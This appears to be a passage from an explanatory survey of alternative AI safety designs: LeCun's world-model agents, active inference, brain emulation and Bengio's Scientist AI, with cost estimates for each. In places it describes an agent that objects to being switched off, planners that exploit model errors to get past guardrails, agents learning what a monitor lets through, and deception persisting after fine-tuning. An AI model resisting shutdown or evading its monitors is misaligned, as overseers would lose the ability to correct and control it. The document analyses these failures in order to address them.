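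The friendly terms have a different problem. LeCun suggests making it pleasant for the agent to see people happy. Byrnes imagines engineers doing this by having people rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, training a network to predict the ratings, and freezing that network inside the cost module. The agent might then find that a film of smiling faces with an odd texture scores higher than any real person, try to watch it forever, and object if somebody tried to switch it off. Freezing the network keeps the agent from rewriting its goal but doesn't correct mistakes in that goal.

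An intrinsic cost that is meant to be fixed may still change in practice. Its inputs come from the perception module and the world model, which keep learning, so it can go out of date in the same way as honesty labels in brain-like AI. RoboJEPA avoids this by freezing its encoder, but a frozen encoder can't form new concepts when the world changes. LeCun also lets the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks, so whatever controls the configurator has some control over the agent's basic drives.

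These objections don't rule out a narrow robot with a good list of prohibitions. Engineers can specify a speed limit for a factory arm working near people without a theory of happiness. LeCun's approach looks most useful for such robots, which fits AMI's interest in manufacturing and robotics. For an agent that runs a company or does research, he relies on social drives that nobody has specified, and Byrnes says work on such an agent should stop until someone specifies them.

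### Active inference

In active inference, an agent makes its model of the world fit what it observes through perception, which updates its beliefs, and action, which changes the world. A fish's model, for example, assigns a high probability to being in water, and the fish acts to stay there. The agent's preferences are therefore part of its model, as prior beliefs about which states it will be in, and the theory has no separate reward.

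In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which Friston co-wrote, an agent favours plans with a low expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence of the states the agent predicts from the states it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state.

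Suppose a delivery robot prefers a 99% chance that its parcel stays dry. By the river, the chance is 90%, and the robot's damp sensor is wrong 1% of the time. In a tunnel, the chance is 99%, but interference makes the sensor wrong 20% of the time. In nats, the results are:

| Route | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Tunnel | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robot takes the river path, where the parcel is ten times as likely to get wet, because it can see more clearly what is happening there. Avoiding ambiguity makes the outcome worse here, though it is often sensible, since an agent that can't tell whether it has caused harm can't correct it. A route that was certain to keep the parcel dry would have a risk term of 0.01, slightly more than the tunnel's, because the robot tries to match its preferred probabilities rather than exceed them. If designers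 specified a tolerable rate of accidents, the agent would therefore aim for that rate.

Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent learn other people's models of the world, which contain their preferences, and act to fulfil those preferences, so that designers don't have to write them all by hand. As an example, they sketch Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in mathematical form, with an agent that acts cautiously to keep other agents from faring badly. They think this approach goes further than safeguards on behaviour because the agent would take the other person's point of view. Unlike in LeCun's design, the people around the agent would set its goal through the way they live.

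Inferring a preference from behaviour is difficult because behaviour also depends on what a person believes. A woman who drives towards a closed bridge may want to see the river, or she may not know that the bridge is closed. Active inference adds a difficulty by expressing preferences as expectations. A smoker who is trying to quit may expect to smoke tomorrow, and an agent that mistook this expectation for a preference would buy the cigarettes. Two people can also want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

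The paper is a research plan and reports no alignment experiments. Da Costa and colleagues say that an active inference agent's behaviour depends entirely on its model, and that choosing the right kind of model is an open problem. LeCun's design has the same safety gap because its cost function has not been written. Active inference agents can also learn preferences from data, which can correct a bad preference or introduce one.

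### AXIOM

The best evidence that active inference can produce a capable agent comes from simple video games. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that starts with a few assumptions about objects. One part of its model divides the pixels into objects and adds a component for each new object. Another learns common kinds of motion, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A third learns how objects affect each other and which events lead to rewards. The agent updates the model one frame at a time by approximate Bayesian inference.

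AXIOM's developers built Gameworld 10k, a set of games that tests how well an agent plays after only 10,000 interactions. Da Costa and colleagues report that AXIOM mastered such games within that limit, using much less data and computing power than deep reinforcement learning needs.

Engineers can inspect a model like this more easily than a large neural network. They can see, for example, if it has no component for a ball hitting a wall. But AXIOM's games had only a few clearly separate objects on a plain background, far fewer than the hundreds in a kitchen, which overlap, bend and spill. The games also supplied the rewards, and AXIOM never had to work out what another agent wanted. The results therefore support the theory's account of learning but do not test its account of alignment.

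### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

Both designs tend to pick plans that their model overrates, as does an agent that searches for actions Bengio's guardrail will pass. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed. The chosen plan will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error if there are 10 plans, and by about 3.2 if there are 1,000. V-JEPA 2's planner scores 800 candidates in each of ten rounds to choose one action.

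Assran and colleagues don't let their planner consider any movement longer than about 13 centimetres, because large movements were rare in the training data and the model predicts them less well. This works for a robot arm on a table, but a similar limit would exclude the most useful plans of an agent that designs new technology, since those plans would be unlike anything in its data.

Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA's predictions on sequences of actions that robots had already carried out. But a planner searches through sequences nobody has recorded, so the average error in those tests is a poor guide to how accurate the predictions will be for the plans it picks. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives bounds on regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best one. Low regret only means that the agent optimises its objective well, and that objective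 may itself contain mistakes.

Agents could instead avoid plans whose results they can't predict. LeCun wants future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are, but mainly for the sake of curiosity. He told Manyika that when an agent is unsure what an action would do, it should take the action and learn from the result, like an infant who keeps dropping toys from a highchair. Active inference also pushes agents to seek information, because they minimise expected free energy. Learning this way is useful when the experiment is harmless, as with falling toys, but dangerous when an agent is unsure whether a chemical is explosive. Bengio's planned agent would hold back when its estimate of harm is uncertain.

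People could also check a plan before the agent carries it out, since the world model has already predicted the outcome. With JEPA, that prediction is a list of numbers nobody can read. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn the numbers into video, and the videos clearly show how larger models keep track of objects for longer. But the separate network has to fill in three of every four frames itself, so a person checking the video for signs of danger would partly be relying on that network's guesses.

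Researchers could test the exploitation problem now, because Zholus and colleagues have released their models and code. They could place a fragile object near the robot arm's path, add a guardrail term that penalizes hitting it, and run the planner with 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 candidate plans. If the arm hit the object more often as the search grew, even though the predicted harm fell, the guardrail would be failing in the way Byrnes expects.

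## Safety from brain recordings and brain emulation

LeCun's agents and active inference agents both need somebody to supply the right goals or a reliable way of learning them. Copying a human brain might avoid that problem, because the brain already contains whatever makes most people cautious and reasonably decent. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues develop this idea into a research roadmap in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They point out that people are the only agents known to have general intelligence. People also cope with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely, work out what others mean and cooperate. If these traits come partly from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, an AI system that shared the relevant parts might have the traits too.

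The main routes in the roadmap differ in what they copy and in whether they keep next-token pretraining:

| Route | What researchers would copy | Keeps next-token pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | The wiring and dynamics of individual neurons | No |
| Embodied digital twin | Brain activity, body and behaviour | No |
| Sensory digital twin | How the brain responds to sights or sounds | No, but it replaces only the senses |
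| Inferring the brain's objectives | What the brain's learning optimises | No |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Brain activity during a task | Yes |

An embodied digital twin is still quite similar to a language model. The network learns to predict the next moment of brain activity and movement, then gets a virtual body and further training, possibly with RL. Bengio's objection to imitation applies here too, since the recordings come from brains that want to survive.

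### Robustness from brain data

The best evidence that brain data can make AI safer comes from vision. An image classifier may correctly label a photograph of a chihuahua, then confidently call it a microwave after a change too small for people to see. Researchers have tried to prevent such errors by making a network's internal activity more like an animal's response to the same pictures, or by designing its first layers to resemble the visual cortex. Mineault and colleagues collected these results:

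| Source of brain data | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 neurons in a higher visual area of macaques | Small adversarial changes | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | Strong adversarial changes | 18.1% to 37.1% |
| 458 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | Distorted pictures | 9.0% |

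These gains are measured against ordinary networks, but the usual defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it. Mineault and colleagues compared the two methods on a small artificial task, with a robust network standing in for the brain. Under attack, a student network that learned only from the robust network's labels was right 45% of the time. Training the student to match the robust network's internal activity as well raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the methods added at most one percentage point, which developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing power. On a harder image task, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as the researchers added noise to the activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

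So brain data can help, but probably not much more than existing methods. These experiments also test only perception, and a network that recognises objects reliably could still have harmful goals.

### How much recording a digital twin needs

A digital twin could reduce the noise by learning from many recordings. It has a shared core, which turns a picture into useful features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which combines those features to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. Mineault and colleagues found that accuracy follows a simple curve:

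share of predictable variation explained = 1/(1 + e^−(a × log t + c))

Here t is the recording time, and a and c are fitted constants. The estimated recording time needed to explain 80% is about 3 hours in a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area of the macaque.

The core needs far more data than the readouts. In one set of mouse recordings, a was 1.13 for the readouts and 0.15 for the core. With natural logarithms, going from 50% to 80% takes about 3.4 times as much data for a readout, while raising the limit the core puts on accuracy by the same amount takes about 10,000 times as much. However, researchers can pool recordings from several animals to train the core. With a core trained on eight mice, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave the same accuracy as 76 minutes without the shared core.

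Mineault and colleagues consider such twins feasible for animals and more speculative for humans. Stanford has since started the largest attempt to build them for humans. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the university plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, in line with the tens or hundreds of hours that Mineault and colleagues recommend. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount. But each point in a functional MRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and very different models can fit such data equally well.

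### Inferring what the brain optimises

Researchers could try to find the objective that produced the brain's activity and train a new network on that, instead of copying the activity itself. They could search for it by training networks on different objectives and checking which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine benchmarks measuring this match for vision had barely changed in six years.

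A good match may also reveal little about the objective. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains were presumably not translating from German.

Rewards may be easier to find, because some dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In a simple model without discounting,

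reward = dopamine signal + value expected before − value expected after

Suppose a thirsty mouse expects a value of 0.5, takes a drink, and then expects a further 0.2. If the dopamine signal is 0.6, the drink was worth 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9. In practice, researchers have to infer the expectations, and the signals differ between neurons and change with the animal's internal state.

Human rewards could be safer to copy than a fixed score because many of them fade. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, and an AI with similar drives might stop making paperclips before it had used up the planet. But people's desire for food fades less completely, and Mineault and colleagues discuss the possibility that money works through the same pathways. Designers would have to leave out the drives that make some people insatiable, so they would face the same problem of choosing drives that Byrnes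 does.

### Fine-tuning on brain data

Fine-tuning on brain recordings is the easiest approach to try now. Speech models fine-tuned on brain scans of people listening to stories got better at tasks that depend on meaning. But researchers who fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions found no benefit, possibly because they had too little data.

Simply asking people may also yield more information than scanning their brains. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, while the best functional MRI result in the roadmap's survey is about 7. Scans would be more useful where people can't explain what they are doing or would lie about it. A language model that learned from such scans might behave better, but it would still have begun by imitating human writing.

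### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

Brain emulation is the most complete form of copying. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation, which produces a system's outputs through the same internal causes, from simulation, which only has to reproduce the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

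The fruit fly is the most advanced case of brain emulation. In 2024, researchers published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult female's brain, and a group at Berkeley built a simulation from it. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. When the group sent a sugar signal to the simulated taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

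In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly brain with 139,255 neurons to a simulated body that can walk, turn and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports a map of a male fruit fly's brain, with more than 300 million connections.

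Work on mammals is much further behind. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers had also recorded activity in the same animal, which makes the dataset especially valuable for studying how structure relates to function.

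Much larger simulations exist, but they estimate most of the wiring. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, built from databases of cell types and connections. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed.

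### What the wiring leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't determine what a brain does. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, and another neuron connects to it through 20 synapses. If each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts, the total is 6 and the neuron doesn't fire. If each adds 0.4, the total is 8 and it does, even though the wiring is the same. A synapse's size is only a rough indication of its strength. Most wiring diagrams also leave out the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

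The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published a map of their wiring in 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

Learning is even harder to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a critical essay from 2026, explains that researchers would need to watch individual synapses change over hours or days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Errors in the learning rules could change a person much as long-term drug use does. The essay suggests that an emulated person might turn out "effectively drunk or insane". No one has shown that a memory can be read from a preserved brain. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, helps run a contest with a $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration.

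This gap is a serious safety problem because a person's values show in how they respond to years of new experience. We can't tell whether a model would stay kind over that time from its ability to reproduce a few minutes of brain activity.

### Cost and timing

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons now estimates that a mouse map would take about five years and cost $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. His estimate relies on swelling the tissue to make neurons easier to see, using proteins to label each neuron with its own colour, and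 tracing the connections with AI.

Estimates of the cost of mapping a human brain vary widely. Mineault and colleagues estimate $20 trillion to $59 trillion by extrapolating from electron microscopy, but they think newer optical methods could bring the cost below $1 billion within ten years, or about one cent per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or about $86 billion for a human brain.

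A map is only one part of an emulation. Schons expects the first human emulation in the next few decades, not the next few years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Language models are improving much faster than emulation research. AI could speed up the tracing and modelling, but people or robots would still have to prepare and scan the tissue and test the method on animals. According to the 2026 essay, the first human emulation could easily take more than a year even with superintelligent help.

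Running an emulation would also be expensive. The essay's central estimate is that emulating one person at one to five times human speed would take 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. It concludes that emulations could help with the transition to advanced AI only if countries first agreed to stop developing other kinds of advanced AI. That seems right if emulations have to compete with language models, though research on small brains could still teach people something about safe drives.

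Recent work that combines neuroscience and AI is not always aimed at safety, either. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a roadmap based on a US National Science Foundation workshop, concentrates on what current AI can't do well, such as interacting with the physical world and learning efficiently. Progress on those problems could make AI more capable without making it safer.

### Copying a person

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulation might be a safer route to general AI. People would understand an emulated mind because it came from a human, it would inherit human values, and the huge investment required would give the world warning. Mineault and colleagues point out problems with all three. People may not understand a mind that runs much faster than theirs, human values include aggression and a desire for power, and rough early emulations could speed up work on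 better ones. They reply that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives, which is a reasonable standard but far from a guarantee of safety.

Proponents would rather copy selectively, keeping robust perception and cooperation and leaving out the traits that lead people to deceive or dominate others. This is sensible for a digital twin of a sensory system, where researchers can choose what to copy. A whole-brain emulation also copies the unwanted traits, and removing one would require knowing which circuits produce it and what else they do. Choosing an admirable person to emulate wouldn't guarantee safety, because nobody knows how that person would behave as thousands of fast copies with far more power than any human has had.

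An emulation might also be a person with interests of its own. With current methods, scanning would destroy the original brain, so a volunteer would have to agree to die, at least temporarily, and the copy would live with the consequences of that decision. Early versions might suffer from errors that their makers didn't understand. Training a less compute-intensive network to imitate an emulation could also mean making the emulation live through years of experience just to produce data.

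Many ordinary AI safety measures would also become hard to justify. Developers run models in isolation, read their internal activity, test them with false scenarios and shut them down. If an emulation is conscious, doing the same to it could amount to imprisonment, deception and killing. A more faithful copy of a human mind would have a stronger claim to rights that limit how researchers could control it.

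## What each proposal could keep from today's language models

A brain emulation could keep very little from today's language models except the kind of chips they run on. Scientist AI could keep nearly everything except the trained weights. Those weights hold whatever the network learned in pretraining, including any human drives it picked up, so anyone who wants to reuse them has to check whether Scientist AI's safety argument still works.

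| Proposal | Data | Network | Objective | Role of RL | Assurance | Largest system so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present language models | Raw text | Transformer | Next token, then reward | Large | Tests and monitoring | Commercial models such as Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Scientist AI, from scratch | The same text, contextualized | The same | Probability that a statement is true | None based on outcomes | Theorem with two unmeasured quantities | No Predictor in the 2026 paper |
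| Scientist AI, fine-tuned | Raw text, then contextualized text | Pretrained transformer | Next token, then truth | None added | Experiments | Planned on open models |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any | Any, behind a checker | Any | Allowed | Proof that relies on a world model | Verified software such as zlib |
| Brain-like AI | The agent's own experience | New learning algorithm | Innate drives | Central | None yet | None |
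| LeCun's design | Video and robot records | Encoder and predictor | Predict representations, then minimise a cost | Small | None yet | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters |
| Active inference | Observations | Structured Bayesian model | Low expected free energy | None needed | None yet | AXIOM, on simple games |
| Brain emulation | Brain maps and recordings | Model neurons | Match a real brain | None needed | None yet | Fly brain, about 140,000 neurons |

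Guaranteed safe AI loses the least by starting from a pretrained model, because a proof is valid no matter what produced the action. The language model keeps all its training but can't act without a proof. Bengio and colleagues similarly allow the code around their Predictor to consult an untrusted agent, as long as the Predictor checks what the agent proposes. But this check is a neural network's estimate, so the Predictor's own training matters, and the Predictor is the part they want to train from scratch.

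Byrnes thinks giving up pretraining would make safety harder, because pretraining is the reason today's models are mostly nice. Dalrymple has also come to think that pretraining gives models a grasp of what is good. Bengio's case for discarding the weights depends on the claim that imitating people is itself a serious danger, which Byrnes and Dalrymple don't share, although they also advocate new designs.

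### Getting next-token predictions back

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor can capture as much about text as a language model, because one can recover next-token predictions from it. Suppose the Predictor's only information is that Anna wrote a sentence beginning "She poured the". The statement "Anna's next word is 'tea'" is true if she wrote any sentence beginning "She poured the tea". If only three such sentences are possible, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, the statement has a probability of 10%. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives a full set of next-token probabilities.

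To answer all these questions correctly, the Predictor must learn as much about how people write as a language model that predicts the same text equally well. Contextualization also adds labels to the text without deleting any of it. So the design doesn't force a loss of knowledge. But this argument applies to a Predictor that is already close to its target, and doesn't show how much training it takes to get there. A network that also has to estimate whether each claim is true may have less capacity left for text than a language model of the same size.

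Recovering a language model from the Predictor would also be slow. A language model gives probabilities for 100,000 tokens in one pass, while the Predictor gives one probability per query. A program could query whether the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary and keep halving the list, choosing a token in about 17 queries, but writing even an email this way would take a lot of computation. The result would also be equivalent to a model that has only been pretrained, without the abilities that current models gain in later training.

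LawZero could test the claim on a small Predictor by recovering its next-token probabilities and comparing its perplexity with that of a language model trained on the same text. Perplexities of 3.3 for the Predictor and 3.2 for the language model would support the claim at that scale. If the Predictor's perplexity were 6, it would be losing a lot of knowledge about text because of the new objective.

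### What a pretrained start does to the guarantee

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model with the Scientist AI objective would lose the mathematical guarantee. Under the definitions in the 2026 paper, the safety bound starts from the share of dangerous Predictors among networks with random starting weights, and it holds only if training never produces a kind of Predictor that had zero probability at the start. If a developer starts from one pretrained model, everything else has zero probability, so the first training step breaks this condition.

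Adding random noise to the pretrained weights could repair this formally. But the bound would then depend on how many noisy copies of one language model are dangerous, and the copies would share its biases. If the original had learned to underestimate the harm done by AI systems like itself, perhaps 90% of the copies in some loss band would do the same. The bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor would then be at least 90%, which is too high to be useful. Random networks don't share a bias like this, since they haven't been trained.

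Starting from a pretrained model also breaks the requirement that the Predictor train only on contextualized data, because pretraining uses raw text. If the model has been through RL, it breaks another requirement, since its developers have selected it for the consequences of its outputs. Bengio would therefore prefer to fine-tune a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. Even a base model can pick up some effects of RL if its training text includes output from models that went through RL.

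Factual syntax may also suffer from starting with a pretrained network. Training from scratch exposes the network to the difference between "somebody said x" and "x is true" from the beginning. A pretrained network can already predict fairly well what a careful expert would say, and the easiest way for it to learn the new syntax may be to treat "x is true" as "a careful expert would say x". A new network could make the same mistake, but it would first have to learn to predict the expert.

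Bengio thinks the fine-tuned version will probably still work if developers are willing to do enough fine-tuning. Anthropic's experiments offer some support for this, since a modest amount of training on ethical reasoning changed behaviour in very different situations. But in the experiments on conditional misalignment, some prompts still triggered the old behaviour after later training on good examples. A fine-tuned Scientist AI might likewise be honest when a query uses the new syntax but go back to imitation when given raw text, so testers should try both.

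### Two kinds of experiment

In its first planned experiment, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch. It would compare each with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) of the same size, trained on the same data. Few developers publish their training data, so there are few models to choose from. The training data is public for the OLMo models, which include the small model in the peer-preservation replication.

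Bengio wants to compare the two models on both ability and honesty. Most tests of misbehaviour would be unfair for comparing honesty, because a Predictor that only returns probabilities can't do things like blackmail and would get a perfect score. A fairer test would have both models estimate the probability that a popular misconception is true, or that a proposed action would cause harm, then score the estimates against known results.

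The second experiment would fine-tune a larger pretrained model and measure deception as the fine-tuning continues. Bengio hopes that deception will keep falling while ability stays the same. But in LawZero's early experiments, most open-weight models did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks.

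A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary text with the next-token loss, would be a useful control. If the model's score falls from 70 to 62 after Scientist AI training, and the control's falls from 70 to 63, the Scientist AI training accounts for only one of the eight lost points. The control would also show whether any gain in honesty came from the new method or just from more training.

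A bad result would be stronger evidence against Bengio's proposal if the model had been trained from scratch than if it had been fine-tuned. If a fine-tuned model stayed deceptive, Bengio could attribute that to behavior learned in pretraining. That explanation wouldn't apply to a model trained from scratch, although he could still say it was too small.

LawZero needs the contextualized data before it can run either experiment, and Bengio plans to start by releasing the software that produces it. Engineers would choose one syntax for each source. For example, they would mark the contents of a database of machine-checked proofs as fact, but not those of a newspaper archive. Wiblin suggested using language models to extract who said what and when, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. So even a Predictor trained from scratch would depend on a pretrained model to prepare its data. Choosing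 the syntax by source limits the damage from that model's errors. If it misreads a newspaper, it might attribute a claim to the wrong minister, but it couldn't mark the claim as fact.

### Money and computing power

By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million in donations. In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave it C$300 million, or US$216 million according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), about a fifth of what LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised in its first round. BetaKit reports that LawZero will get dedicated computing from the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. In July, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA but didn't give its size. Patriquin (2026) counted roughly 40 staff in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, and LawZero's executive director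 expected 100 within a year.

To see how far LawZero's money might go, suppose that a frontier model takes 10^26 operations to train. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. A model with 10 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, would then need

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations

which is about 1/1,700 of 10^26. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The small model would cost about $83,000 to train, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. On these assumptions, LawZero can afford hundreds of small experiments. It can't run them without a working training objective and contextualized data, so those are more likely to hold it up than money.

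The full-scale figure looks affordable too, but it covers only one successful run of an ordinary language model, not salaries, data or failed attempts. Scientist AI may also need more computing for the same data. Bengio doesn't expect the cost to be significantly different, but whenever the Predictor learns from a claim, it has to estimate whether that claim and any other latent statements the Explainer proposes are true. If each record needed ten such estimates, and each took as much computing as the record itself, the run would cost about $1.5 billion, closer to the billions Bengio says a full-scale model would take.

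Preparing the data would take much less computation. A language model with 10 billion weights needs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. Reading 10 trillion tokens and writing another 10 trillion would take 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of 10^26. A larger model would make fewer mistakes, and LawZero could use one ten times the size with 4% of 10^26 operations.

### Whether a capable system needs rewards

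Bengio says he once showed a group of RL researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." Byrnes shares Bengio's worry about rewarding AI for results, but he expects the most capable AI to depend on RL, so he wants to design better rewards instead of doing without them.

If Byrnes is right about where ability comes from, a Scientist AI would be safe but too weak to replace anything. Wiblin raised a version of this worry when he said that, a year or two earlier, language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page and needed a lot of extra training to be useful. Bengio answered that a Predictor can learn from records of what happened when any agent clicked a button, then estimate which click will get the user what they want. He compares this to model-based RL, in which an agent learns how the world responds and uses all its past experience to choose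 actions.

But other agents' records have gaps. An agent that always books the right train never shows how to recover from booking the wrong one. Developers could record the new agent's own mistakes and include them in the data for the next training run. Bengio and colleagues permit this as long as training rewards only accurate prediction of the records. Learning this way would be slower than RL, where a model can retry a task within minutes. To test the difference directly, developers could train the Predictor and an RL agent on the same records of web browsing, let the RL agent practise as well, and measure how far the Predictor falls behind.

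Guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on the answer to this question, because its checker can reject the unsafe actions of an agent trained entirely on rewards. ARIA's original plan used a process similar to RL to train its controllers. The answer matters more for LeCun's proposal, which also requires prediction to be enough because its agents plan instead of learning by practice.

### Arriving in time

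All these designs have to catch up with language models that keep improving. METR estimated that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so the extrapolation may well fail. But even if progress only stays at double speed, a design that takes three years to build will compete with language models that have made six years of progress at the old rate.

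By that standard, brain emulation is almost certainly too late. Bengio says the agentic version of Scientist AI may take years rather than months. He accepts that it might not come fast enough, and has planned for what he calls an "anytime answer", which starts with an early, rough system that may not meet the theorem's conditions and moves to versions with stronger guarantees if there is time. The first version would be a guardrail, either a small one or a fine-tuned open-weight model. Companies could add it to the monitors on their existing agents without retraining the agents or waiting for the theorem's assumptions to be tested. Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is such a tool.

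Companies already use language models to monitor other language models, and Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had Claude Mythos monitor itself. A guardrail with a different training history could catch harm that such a monitor misses, even if the guardrail were less intelligent. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and a company's monitor misses 10% of them, or 100. If the guardrail also misses 10%, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, 10 harmful actions get past both.

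But LawZero's quickest route to a guardrail, fine-tuning an open-weight model, gives up some of that independence, because such a model has also learned from human writing. If the guardrail missed half of the 100 harmful actions that the monitor missed, 50 would get through. The guardrail would still be worth having, since it would halve the harm. It would be less useful if the agent learned what it lets through. The early version is more vulnerable to this because Bengio's solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, which he can't do when the agent belongs to another company.

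Bengio says a guardrail would allow more time for the ambitious version, but it would do so only by making a disaster less likely in the meantime, not by slowing anyone down. If companies responded to the guardrail by giving more powerful agents more access, some of that benefit would disappear.

Wiblin used a numerical example to argue for working on present models. If there is a 50% chance of disaster and simple fixes could reduce it to 10%, the fixes are worth four times as much as a perfect design that removes the last 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that people should do both, since his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. Wiblin's numbers were only illustrative, and they favour the fixes because he assumed the fixes would work well. If the fixes reduced the risk only to 40%, the new design would be worth four times as much as the fixes, provided it arrived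 in time.

Companies would have to adopt the design. Bengio thinks the leading ones are too absorbed in competing to give a different method much attention, and that this is a bigger obstacle than money. He expects early demand from fields where mistakes are expensive, such as banking, and hopes a coalition of governments might pay for a full-scale version. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he also calls on companies, governments and the people who work in AI labs to stop developing ever more capable systems, so he isn't relying on the guardrail alone to gain time.
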